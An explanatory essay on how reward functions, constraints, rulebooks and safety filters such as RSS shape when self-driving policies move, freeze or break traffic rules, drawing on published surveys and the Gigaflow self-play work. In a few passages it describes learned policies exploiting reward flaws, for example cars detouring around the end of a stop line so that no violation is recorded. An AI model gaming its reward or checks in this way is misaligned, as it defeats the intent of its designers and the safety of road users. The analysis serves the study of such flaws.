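Even when a reward depends on the scene, someone has to write the condition correctly. One such reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues scores the car on how closely its speed matches a desired speed, which a program sets from the traffic lights and obstacles in the simulator. A training drive ends with a penalty if the car stands still for no reason, but being behind an obstacle counts as a reason. If the desired speed behind a parked van is zero, the car earns the full speed reward for every moment it stays there. The drive also ends with a penalty if the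 car moves more than two metres from its planned path, which rules out pulling out around the van unless the planned path goes round it. The reward could therefore keep the car behind the van, even though it distinguishes justified stops from unjustified ones.

### The collision risk that published rewards accept

Besides objecting to single terms, Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for finding flaws in a reward and apply them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information.

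One check compares two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher. The table shows the scores Knox and colleagues calculated for four of them.

| Reward designed for | Standing still | Crashing halfway | Arriving |
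|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, 1 km trip | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 1 km trip | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |

The roundabout reward shows how this happens, because its collision penalty is tiny compared with the reward for moving. At its best speed, the car gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second. Colliding and leaving the lane together subtract 11 points, which the car regains in less than a quarter of a second of driving.

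A second check asks how much collision risk a reward accepts. It uses the same reasoning as the freezing sum. Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score equally:

score for standing still = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

The paper then converts p into kilometres per collision. For the intersection reward, p is 83.5 per cent and a trip is about 20 metres, so driving scores better than staying parked if the car averages more than about 110 metres per collision.

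For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers aged 16 to 17, the worst age group, travel between police-reported collisions, then divided that distance by 37 to estimate the figure for a drunk driver of that age. All nine rewards allowed less safe driving than this. The strictest allowed about one collision per kilometre, 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager.

That most cautious reward, for driving through crowds, also gives no points for arriving. A successful trip scores about −31 because of penalties for time and acceleration, while standing still for two minutes scores −120, so the penalty for standing still is the only reason to move. If an engineer removed the penalty for waiting, as in the repair for red lights, staying parked would score higher than every successful trip.

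A collision penalty large enough to demand human-level safety can keep a policy from learning to drive. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to a figure that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. If a one-kilometre trip is worth 1 point and standing still is worth 0, the freezing formula implies that the penalty must be about 829,000 points to make any driving less safe than this score worse than standing still. With that penalty, a policy early in training that crashes on one trip in ten would lose about 83,000 points per trip on average. It could avoid the loss by never moving, so training would teach it to stay parked, and it would get no practice at driving.

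Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its full value as the policy improves. In their view, the true reward should reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road, and any temporary help for the learner should be a separate term that disappears before training ends.

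At least 13 of the 19 rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed mixed the true reward with extra terms, such as a bonus for keeping to the lane centre. There are known ways to add such terms without changing which policies score best. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the papers that did this mixing in detail, and none separated the extra terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that the best policies would stay the same. In one of the eight, a racing project, the researchers reported that their cars took poor lines through bends partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

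Passengers want progress, but rewarding it also has a flaw. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a car that always stops halfway receives as much, on average, as a car that completes half its trips and declines the other half before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. A car that freezes behind a van halfway through its journey still receives half the progress reward, even though it has stranded its passenger.

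They find it even harder to set a penalty for breaking the law. The penalty could match what a human driver would face for the offence, but fines, time lost to the courts and time in prison come in different units, and it would leave out the harm to everyone else. One suggestion is to express everything in money, as governments already do for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This would at least replace trial and error with numbers that people could debate, and it would make the trade-offs explicit. But a policy would still run a red light whenever the time saved was worth more than the penalty.

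A reward with an acceptable collision risk of 16.5 per cent fails to rule out a policy that crashes on that share of its trips, and a policy trained on it may take too much risk to save time. The reward does not train a car to crash that often, because a safe arrival still scores higher than a crash. The results depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, but including it would do little to improve the CARLA reward. At a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only about a twentieth of its full penalty in the choice of whether to set off.

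The survey covers published research, and companies rarely publish the reward functions they use, so its figures are weak evidence about today's robotaxis. A company could, however, compare scores this way for its own reward function in an afternoon.

### Freezing that comes from the predictions

So far, we have taken the collision risk p as given, but it is often the part that is wrong. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots that move through crowds and described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner judges every path forward to be unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, even though there is usually a way through.

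One cause of freezing is growing uncertainty. A simple planner predicts each person's path by assuming they will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. These predictions are less certain further into the future, so the area where each person might be gets larger. A few seconds ahead, these areas overlap and cover the floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Better predictions help, and much early work on freezing aimed to provide them.

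The other cause remains even when predictions are perfect. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument. Suppose the planner has an exact prediction of where everyone will walk, and it looks for the path with the lowest total of length plus collision penalties. Because the room has a fixed size, each additional person leaves less free space, and the total for even the best path rises. With enough people, no acceptable path is left, and uncertainty can only make this worse.

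People make room for each other, and the mistake is to treat their paths as fixed whatever the robot does. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot leave no gap, but they will usually move apart as it approaches. A planner that doesn't account for this treats the way between them as blocked. In one of Trautman's test runs, in a university dining hall, the robot swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall, while the people nearby were walking between one another.

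His solution is to treat the robot as a member of the crowd and predict everyone's movements together, including how each will adjust to the others. He rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will get out of the robot's way, because it would make the robot aggressive and dangerous. The joint model initially assumes some cooperation, but if a person keeps coming, the observations outweigh that assumption and the robot goes around them.

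The dining hall tests support this explanation of freezing only indirectly, because they counted unsafe runs rather than standstills. They do show that modelling cooperation makes a robot safer in a crowd. Trautman and Patel reproduce the results in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*: 63 per cent of 126 runs were unsafe with a planner that ignored cooperation, against 19 per cent of 108 runs with one that modelled it. In the densest crowds, both planners failed consistently.

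The same problem arises when the car has to pass the van in heavy traffic. Suppose the oncoming cars are moving slowly with small gaps, and the next driver would slow down to let the car through. The true collision risk is 0.5 per cent, but a policy that assumes nobody will react estimates it at 90 per cent. With G = 1 and C = 99, the car should go if the risk is below 1 per cent. The true risk is below that threshold, but the car stays because the policy's estimate is above it.

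Changing the weights would not fix this, because they set how much risk is acceptable, and the error is in the estimate of the risk. To make the car go at an estimated risk of 90 per cent, an engineer would have to cut the collision penalty from 99 to about 0.11 or raise the penalty for standing still to 89. Either change would get the car past the van, but it would also send the car out in front of a lorry that really cannot stop, because the new threshold would allow a 90 per cent risk there too.

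Changing the penalty can't correct the opposite error either. If a policy assumes that everyone will always give way, its estimate of p is zero. The collision penalty is multiplied by p, so even a penalty of a million has no effect.

A learned driving policy may have no separate prediction step, but it can acquire either error from its simulator. If it trains among vehicles that replay recorded paths and don't react to it, it learns that pulling out into dense traffic ends in a collision. In self-play the other vehicles react, so the policy can learn that drivers make room, but it could also learn to rely on this too much. To guard against that, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues have up to 5 per cent of the simulated drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments.

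Learning does not automatically remove the problem. Trautman and Patel report that one robot policy trained by reinforcement learning froze in simulated crowds, while another did not freeze but collided too often to be used among people.

A robotaxi can get stuck because of its weights or because of its predictions, and an observer can't tell which from watching it. Engineers with access to the policy can find out by taking the scenes in which the car didn't move, estimating the collision risk that the policy assigned to going, and comparing this with how often careful drivers who went in similar scenes had a collision. If the two figures roughly agree, the weights are keeping the car from moving. If the policy's figure is many times higher, the engineers need to change how it predicts other drivers, or the simulated traffic that it learned from.

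## Limits, rankings and inferred constraints as alternatives

Engineers who distrust hand-set weights can use constrained training, rulebooks or filters, or infer the rules from human driving. Each of these methods removes some guesswork from the design, but engineers usually still have to choose a number somewhere else.

### A limit in place of a weight

Constrained training starts from a statement that a regulator could read, such as "no more than two unlawful line crossings per 100 journeys". It then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit, d:

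maximise expected reward, subject to expected violations ≤ d

The usual method, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out, combines both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = expected reward − λ × (expected violations − d)

Here λ is the multiplier. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and adjusting the multiplier. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives the standard update, in which η is a small step size:

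new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (violations − d))

Suppose d is 2 crossings per 100 journeys, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 0.5. With invented results for the policy, three updates look like this:

| Update | Crossings per 100 journeys | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.15 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.90 |

The term λ × d is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy scores best. At any moment, the policy is maximising its reward minus λ for each crossing, as it would under a fixed penalty weight. If η were zero, the multiplier would never change, and the method would reduce to ordinary training with a penalty of 0.5. Constrained training searches for the weight automatically, and a high final value means that the policy gives up a lot of reward to meet the limit.

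Searching for the multiplier λ protects against one kind of freezing. If λ climbs so high that the policy stops driving, the stationary car crosses no lines, so λ falls by 0.1 at every update until driving earns more reward than staying still. A fixed weight that is too high would not correct itself. But the same mechanism lets the policy break the law up to the limit. If crossing the line unlawfully saves time, λ keeps falling until the policy does it about twice in every 100 journeys.

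In practice the multiplier rarely settles smoothly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains why the multiplier and the number of violations tend to oscillate during training. The update adds up past excesses, so λ peaks just as the policy comes back within the limit, and the policy keeps getting more cautious for a while. To reduce this, the paper makes the multiplier also respond to the current excess and its rate of change. Practical algorithms work from samples, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out, and this adds noise. A policy that averages two crossings per 100 journeys will make none in about 13 per cent of batches of 100, and each such batch lowers the multiplier even though the policy is no safer.

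### What an average leaves open

The limit applies to the average over all journeys, so it doesn't restrict where the violations happen. Suppose a van blocks the lane on ten journeys in every 100, and the program wrongly counts every crossing of the line as a violation. Under a limit of two violations per 100 journeys, the policy can pass about two of the ten vans and has to stay behind the other eight. It will tend to pass the vans where doing so gains the most reward. If the program correctly applies the exception for passing an obstruction, the policy can pass all ten vans lawfully and still make two unlawful crossings to get past queues.

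The average also depends on the simulator's mix of scenes. A policy that meets the limit in a simulated town with few delivery vans could exceed it in a district with many.

Discounting loosens the limit further. Under a common definition of the constraint, given in *SHAPO* (2026), later violations count for less, just as later rewards do. With the discount factor and time step that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used, running a red light ten minutes into a journey would count for about 14 per cent as much as running one at the start.

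One response is to limit the expected violations from each situation separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods in which a second neural network supplies a different multiplier for each state. This could stop a policy from concentrating its violations where they increase reward most. However, adjusting the network for one state also changes its output for others, which makes the oscillations worse.

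None of this helps against evasion. The simulated cars that drove around the end of a stop line committed no recorded violation, so they would have satisfied any limit on violations. A rising multiplier would have made the detour more attractive.

### A limit of zero

If the limit for running red lights is zero (d = 0), the multiplier λ can never fall, because a policy cannot commit fewer than zero violations. Suppose that even the best driving produces 0.5 violations per 100 journeys, perhaps because the simulator sometimes reveals a signal too late for the car to stop. With η at 0.05, λ then rises by 0.025 at every update. If a journey is worth 1 point, the expected penalty exceeds the value of the journey once λ passes 200, after about 8,000 updates. From then on, the policy that maximises L stays parked. A parked car runs no red lights, so λ stays constant and further updates do not make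 driving worthwhile again.

If even a parked car can break a rule, for example by standing where stopping is illegal, no policy meets the limit and the multiplier keeps growing. Both *SHAPO* and *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* define the limit as strictly greater than zero. With such a limit, somebody has to specify how many red lights a car may run. The British test of an acceptably low risk of infractions implies such a number, but the Act doesn't give one.

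### Ranking the rules

With a ranking, designers don't have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one offence. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the approach used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that scores each possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The score might be the time spent above the limit for a speeding rule, or the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies for a rule against harming them. A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with an order of priority that may leave some pairs unranked.

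Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly. When the ranking is complete, this is lexicographic order, in which a rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a lane with an obstacle in it. Their planner compares four paths:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Length |
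|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: runs up behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | second |
| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | third |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks first, followed by clearance, lane keeping and length. Path a is eliminated because it breaks the top rule, b is eliminated because it breaks the clearance rule, and c beats d because it is shorter. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, b wins instead. The planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, made the same choices. It crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher, and squeezed past inside the lane when lane keeping ranked higher.

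Neither ranking leaves the car stuck, but only because both put the rule against being blocked at the top. The fuller rulebook that Censi and colleagues sketch for a robotaxi puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. Huang and colleagues also put the rule that mainly affects traffic efficiency last. A fifth path, in which the car stops well short of the van, would break neither the clearance rule nor the lane rule. If the rule against being blocked ranked below both, the car would choose this path however long the van stayed.

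Moving the blockage rule back to the top causes a problem at the temporary traffic lights. The three waiting cars block the lane just as the van does, so path c ranks first there too, unless someone has defined "blocked" to exclude vehicles that will soon move. A ranking therefore needs the same information about the scene as a penalty weight did. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes with ranked rules, lets the ranking change with the scene. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above the rules of the road, so it can briefly drive against traffic.

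Rankings work best in emergencies. If a car cannot stop in time and can avoid a crash only by crossing a double solid line, a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions first lets the planner cross the line without any tuning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes this as choosing the "lesser evil". A limit of zero can leave the planner without an answer. Censi and colleagues avoid this by deliberately having no concept of an infeasible problem in their rulebooks, so the planner always takes the least bad option.

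The least bad option depends heavily on the ranking. In another of their experiments, they gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was doing 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which protected the operator from blame but made the impact faster.

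A ranked system can also use weights. The method that Censi and colleagues describe allows engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in one of their lane-change experiments the weight in that sum changed the path that the car chose. They report about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code and estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups, which averages some 16 or 17 rules per group.

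### How much risk counts as none

The examples so far assume that a collision either happens or doesn't, but on a real road every movement carries some risk of one. If the top rule is to minimize that risk, a car following a strict ranking must choose the lower-risk option, however small the difference and however much longer it takes. In the freezing calculation, this is equivalent to an infinite collision penalty, which makes the acceptable risk zero.

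A stationary car can also be hit from behind, so the ranking might sometimes favor moving. But the decision would then depend on comparing risks of, say, three in ten million and four in ten million, and a slight error in either estimate would reverse it.

The planner therefore needs a tolerance, but some ways of defining it can leave no best plan. Suppose two plans tie when their collision risks differ by no more than one in a million, and the planner breaks ties by choosing the plan that makes more progress. Waiting has a risk of one in a million, edging out two in a million, and going three in a million, and each makes more progress than the one before. Edging out then beats waiting, and going beats edging out, but waiting beats going because their risks differ by two in a million, so every plan loses to another. Engineers can avoid this cycle by counting every risk below a fixed threshold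 as zero.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and small risks add up over many decisions. A policy that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each decision were allowed a one-in-a-million risk of collision and the policy used the whole allowance every time, its chance of a collision could reach about 3.6 per cent per hour. For a car averaging 50 km/h, that is roughly 600 times the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers. A threshold for the whole journey would be easier to defend, although the planner would have to track how much risk it had already taken.

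Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities on safety and liability should be set in national or global regulation after an informed public debate, not chosen by engineers. The case for setting the threshold the same way is at least as strong, because it determines whether the car moves at all.

### Penalty points for emergencies

Tummala and Inclezan's framework adds up the penalty points that each plan would incur, rather than ranking rules strictly, and searches for the plan that reaches the goal with the fewest points. It is meant for cases in which an agent has a strong reason to break a rule, such as a rescue, and no fully lawful plan would work.

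They illustrate the need for this with a car that has to cross a small town of 14 locations. One plan drives through a crossing while pedestrians are on it and then possibly through a red light. A second goes through a no-entry street and later does 65 mph where the limit is 45. A third takes the same streets as the second but keeps to 45. An earlier version of the framework had an emergency mode that compared plans only by their number of steps, so it treated all three as equally good. With penalty points, the no-entry street adds 3 and the speeding another 3, so the third plan, with 3 points, ranks above the second, with 6.

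Failing to stop for pedestrians also carries a 3-point penalty, so if the light is green, driving at people on a crossing gets the same penalty as entering a no-entry street. Tummala and Inclezan acknowledge problems with the three-point scale and refine the penalty for the pedestrian rule. Any scale that adds up points has a related problem, because enough small offences will always equal a large one.

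The framework does avoid freezing, because a plan has to reach the goal and waiting behind the van for ever would not. However, a mode that permits rule-breaking has no upper limit on the total. If every route to the goal went through an occupied crossing, the planner would pick the one with the lowest total, and only a separate prohibition would stop it. The example also has one car and no uncertainty. A planner on a real street would not know whether the van was about to leave, and so would not know whether a lawful plan existed.

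### Learning the limits from drivers

Much of what makes driving acceptable is not in the Highway Code in any precise form, such as how much room to leave a cyclist who wobbles. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, try to infer such limits from recordings. A neural network looks at how a vehicle's state changes from one moment to the next and assigns the change a cost, φ, that is never negative. Training adjusts the network so that changes common in human driving get a low cost:

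probability of a change ∝ exp(−φ)

A planner then looks for a quick path on which φ never exceeds 0.05. The researchers set other limits by hand, capping speed at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and acceleration at 5 metres per second squared, and requiring a gap of 10 metres to the vehicle in front.

Geng and colleagues trained the system on drone recordings of traffic at an intersection and compared it with three alternatives. CPO is a form of constrained training, MDP-ICL infers a reward from the recordings, and beam search tries sequences of actions without learning any constraints. The table gives their results for the training recording, part of which they held back for testing.

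| Method | Success rate | Mean violation rate | Speed or motion limits broken | Collision limit broken | Learned limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 85.5% | 1.81% | 3.92% | 1.18% | 0% |
| CPO | 89.2% | 1.64% | 2.94% | 0% | 0% |
| MDP-ICL | 87.8% | 1.77% | 4.31% | 0% | 0% |
| Beam search | 79.0% | 2.56% | 7.45% | 1.37% | 0% |

Geng and colleagues write that DRIVE has the lowest mean violation rate, but in their own figures CPO and MDP-ICL both have lower violation rates and higher success rates. They emphasise the 0 per cent in the last column, which is the rate of violating a limit that the system itself inferred. Every method achieved 0 per cent here, even beam search. On recordings from a roundabout and a motorway, DRIVE again never broke the learned limit but broke the collision limit at rates of 4.7 and 4.6 per cent, so keeping to the learned limit did not guarantee safety.

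Inferred limits also reproduce drivers' habits, including unlawful ones. Suppose that on a road with a 30 mph limit, 40 per cent of drivers do 35 and 10 per cent do 30. In a simplified version of the formula, with φ set to zero for the most common speed, driving at 30 gets a φ of ln(40/10), or about 1.4. This is far above the cutoff of 0.05, so the planner would have to reject the lawful speed as abnormal and drive at 35. DRIVE has a hand-set cap to prevent the worst of this, but a single cap of 50 km/h doesn't enforce the limit in a 30 km/h zone. It is more sensible to take exact rules from the law and use recordings only for the open standards, where what careful drivers do is good evidence of what the law requires.

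Engineers can also use recordings to teach a planner to treat being stuck as a fault. The planner in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) scores each candidate path for its resemblance to human driving, then multiplies the path's chance of selection by a learned value between 0 and 1. In training, the target for this value is 0 if the path collides or leaves the road. The target is also 0 for stationary paths, but only once the car has stood still for a set time and at least one safe path would have let it move. This condition is meant to exempt waiting in traffic jams and at red lights.

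At intersections, adding the label for being stuck raised the success rate from 67.4 to 69.2 per cent and the collision rate from 23.1 to 24.6 per cent. In motorway jams, success also rose slightly, but collisions fell from 32.6 to 27.1 per cent. Planners that collide this often provide weak evidence, but the intersection result fits the expected trade-off between waiting and risk.

The label depends on what counts as a "safe" alternative. If safe means only that the car hits nothing and stays on the road, running a red light at an empty junction is a safe alternative, and the label would mark lawful waiting as a fault. The tests could not reveal this because their intersections had no traffic lights. Under this definition, a long enough wait behind the queue at the temporary lights would also count as being stuck whenever the oncoming lane was clear.

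### A filter with a proof

The best-known published design for a filter is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS tries to define the legal duty of reasonable care precisely. A car that follows it can still be in a crash, but is meant never to cause one.

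For a car following another, RSS defines a minimum safe gap:

safe gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula gives the safe gap for the worst case within stated bounds, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

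When the gap is too small, the rear car must respond within its response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stationary, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur along the lane.

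The proof holds for any values of the parameters, so it gives no help in choosing them. Take two cars at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with an invented response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. If every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, the formula also sets how many can pass along a lane in an hour:

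| Assumption | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 21.7 m | 1,850 |
| Response time of 1 second | 32.8 m | 1,290 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 32.9 m | 1,290 |
| Two-second gap, for comparison | 26.8 m | 1,540 |

When cars respond quickly, RSS permits denser traffic than the two-second rule. Adding half a second to the response time cuts the lane's capacity by almost a third, and so does assuming that the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and usefulness and want regulators to set the parameter values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software library for RSS, likewise describes the values as open to discussion and regulation.

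Critics argue that the rules RSS needs for its safety proof slow traffic. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested it on 6,146 car-following scenes recorded in Shanghai and judged the original formula too conservative. They replaced the worst-case acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and added a small gap at standstill. The modified version drove faster and closer to the car in front. However, RSS also made at least 80 per cent of the human drivers' near-crashes less severe.

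Mobileye replies that early, gentle braking need not slow traffic. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) contrast it with cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens every journey by about two thirds. Their system for human drivers would intervene only when a gap became unsafe, and would increase the braking gradually. This is a reasonable argument for that design, but they don't measure any traffic. The Shanghai results suggest that the original formula does reduce speed somewhat, and that better assumptions can recover part of the loss.

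For the car behind the van, the oncoming lane matters more. RSS has a separate formula for cars approaching head-on, which adds their stopping distances together. Suppose the car passes the van at 20 km/h while another comes towards it at 30 mph. With the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 4 m/s² for the passing car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, the safe gap is about 50 metres. But the cars close by another 95 metres during a five-second pass, so the passing car needs about 145 metres when it sets off. If it pulls out with 100 metres, the gap becomes unsafe halfway past the van, and both cars have to brake. RSS prevents the crash, but it can leave the cars facing each other in the same lane, and the policy has to avoid that.

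RSS can also stop a car permanently where its view is blocked. *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, by Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, extends RSS to junctions where the car has to give way. The car must always be able either to stop before the crossing traffic or to clear the junction safely. If a building hides the main road, the car has to assume that a fast vehicle is just out of sight, so the rule never lets it cross. The car stays stopped because waiting doesn't improve its view.

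Their solution is a third action, "squeeze", in which the car creeps forward at about one metre per second until it can see, even if that takes it into the path of crossing traffic. They regard this as compatible with RSS. Human drivers do the same at such junctions, but unlike the original guarantee, squeezing relies on the hidden driver noticing the car's nose and slowing down.

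## Self-play experiments with adjustable rule weights

In reward conditioning, the network receives its penalty weights as inputs, so a user can change how strictly it treats red lights by changing a number. This is the most literal form of traffic law as a parameter. Self-play suits the method well because the simulator runs many copies of one policy and can give each copy different penalty weights at the same time.

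### How Gigaflow uses its weights

Gigaflow, Apple's simulator, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination and up to three waypoints. At the start of each run, it randomly draws a separate set of weights for each road user, and none of them can see the others' weights. A driver approaching a junction therefore cannot know whether the car on the other road will obey its red light, and has to learn to handle both cases.

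The reward has nine terms. Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point. A collision subtracts a weight between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so even a driver with a weight of 0 loses 1 point in a crash at 36 km/h. Crossing a stop line at a red light subtracts only a weight between 0 and 1. Some drivers in training therefore lose almost nothing by running a red light, and even the strictest lose at most 1 point, the same amount they earn for reaching a waypoint.

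Gigaflow also has region terms, one of which rewards the car for staying near a preferred line along the lane. A lane-centre bias, drawn for each driver, shifts this line up to half a metre to either side of the middle, so that the simulated traffic includes drivers who keep close to the kerb and drivers who keep close to the centre line. A car that drives half a metre from its preferred line for a minute loses about 0.24 points at the highest centring weight and less than 0.01 at the lowest.

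Another region term discourages driving against the direction of the lane. For a car heading straight the wrong way, it comes to roughly:

penalty per second = w × (1 + s × speed)

Here w is a weight of at most 0.025, s is a number between 0 and 1, and speed is in metres per second. At the strictest settings, w = 0.025 and s = 1, a car that takes five seconds to pass the delivery van at 20 km/h loses about 0.82 points, a little less than one waypoint is worth. Over the same distance, it loses 0.94 at 10 km/h and 0.76 at 40 km/h. Most of the penalty depends on distance rather than time, so the car gains little by rushing past the van, which makes this version of the term better than a flat penalty per second. At the most relaxed settings, the car loses about a thousandth of a point for the five-second pass.

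None of the terms covers the paint on the road. The policy's inputs describe lanes, road edges and stop lines but not whether a line is solid or dashed, so no choice of weights could make it treat the two differently. There is also no penalty for speeding. The simulator caps each car's speed, so the policy never chooses whether to obey a limit.

### Waiting at red lights

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds in training to counter what they call the "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization". A driver with a substantial red-light weight never gains by running a red light that short.

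The researchers attribute the trained policy's patience at lights much longer than those in training to its "reactive nature". The network has no memory, so its inputs after two minutes at a red light are much the same as after two seconds, and in training the light always changed soon after such inputs. The policy therefore acts as if every red light is about to change, and it would probably keep the car waiting indefinitely at a light stuck on red. Some lights in the simulator stay green throughout a run, but none stay red, so the policy can't learn in training how to handle one that does.

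Exempting stationary cars from the time penalty serves the same purpose, but the penalty is only 0.0015 points per minute of driving. A separate bonus for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much, 0.15 points per minute. A waiting car misses this bonus, though it can earn some of it after the light changes. The exemption alone therefore gives a misleading picture of how much reward a car loses by waiting.

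### What the benchmark scores cover

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training uses no recordings of human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. On three sets of routes in CARLA it scored between 92 and 99, while the strongest rival, which they ran themselves, scored between 83 and 92. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.16, against at most 94.3 for other systems.

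These results are impressive for a single policy, but only some of them concern traffic law. The nuPlan score does not include red lights, and the Waymax score, which the team devised, is based on progress, collisions and leaving the road. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The policy did well there, with a red-light violation rate of 0.04 or lower on every set of routes.

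The policy's most quoted figure is three million kilometres driven between incidents. In that test, all 50 cars on the map were copies of the policy with cautious settings, including the highest red-light weight. An incident meant a collision or leaving the road, so running a red light without hitting anyone would not have counted.

It is also unclear whether Gigaflow penalises running stop signs. The paper's main text lists such a penalty, but its detailed reward definition mentions only red lights. This matters for anyone who tries to repeat the work, as the Tartu team found.

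### What changes when someone turns the dial

An input to a network may not affect its output, so researchers have to check that the rule weights change how the policy drives. To find out which had the most effect, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the policy with each set in the same nuPlan scenes, and grouped the resulting paths. The lane-centre bias explained more of the differences between paths than any other setting.

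The bias that moves a car by centimetres within its lane also changed which lane it used. A driver that preferred the right side of its lane tended to choose the left lane, where it could keep to the right and still be far from the road edge. A driver with the opposite preference chose the right lane. In a country where drivers must keep right except to overtake, an engineer who adjusted the bias to give cyclists at the edge more or less room could make the car break the keep-right rule.

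The red-light weight was not among the six most influential settings, perhaps because few of the scenes gave the car a chance to run a red light. The team found that lowering the weight makes the policy more likely to run lights, but this establishes only the direction of the effect. An operator who wanted to rely on the setting would also need to know how many lights per thousand the car runs at a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0.1.

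Sisask and colleagues plotted similar curves for other settings, using data from the last tenth of a training run. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but the rate was flat between weights of 0.25 and 1, so most of the weight's range had no effect. The researchers suggest that a small penalty is enough because cars gain little from hitting the road edge.

The collision figures show that one car's setting has a limited effect on the outcome. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with about 19 per cent expected if the weights had no effect. The other driver's level of care made little difference.

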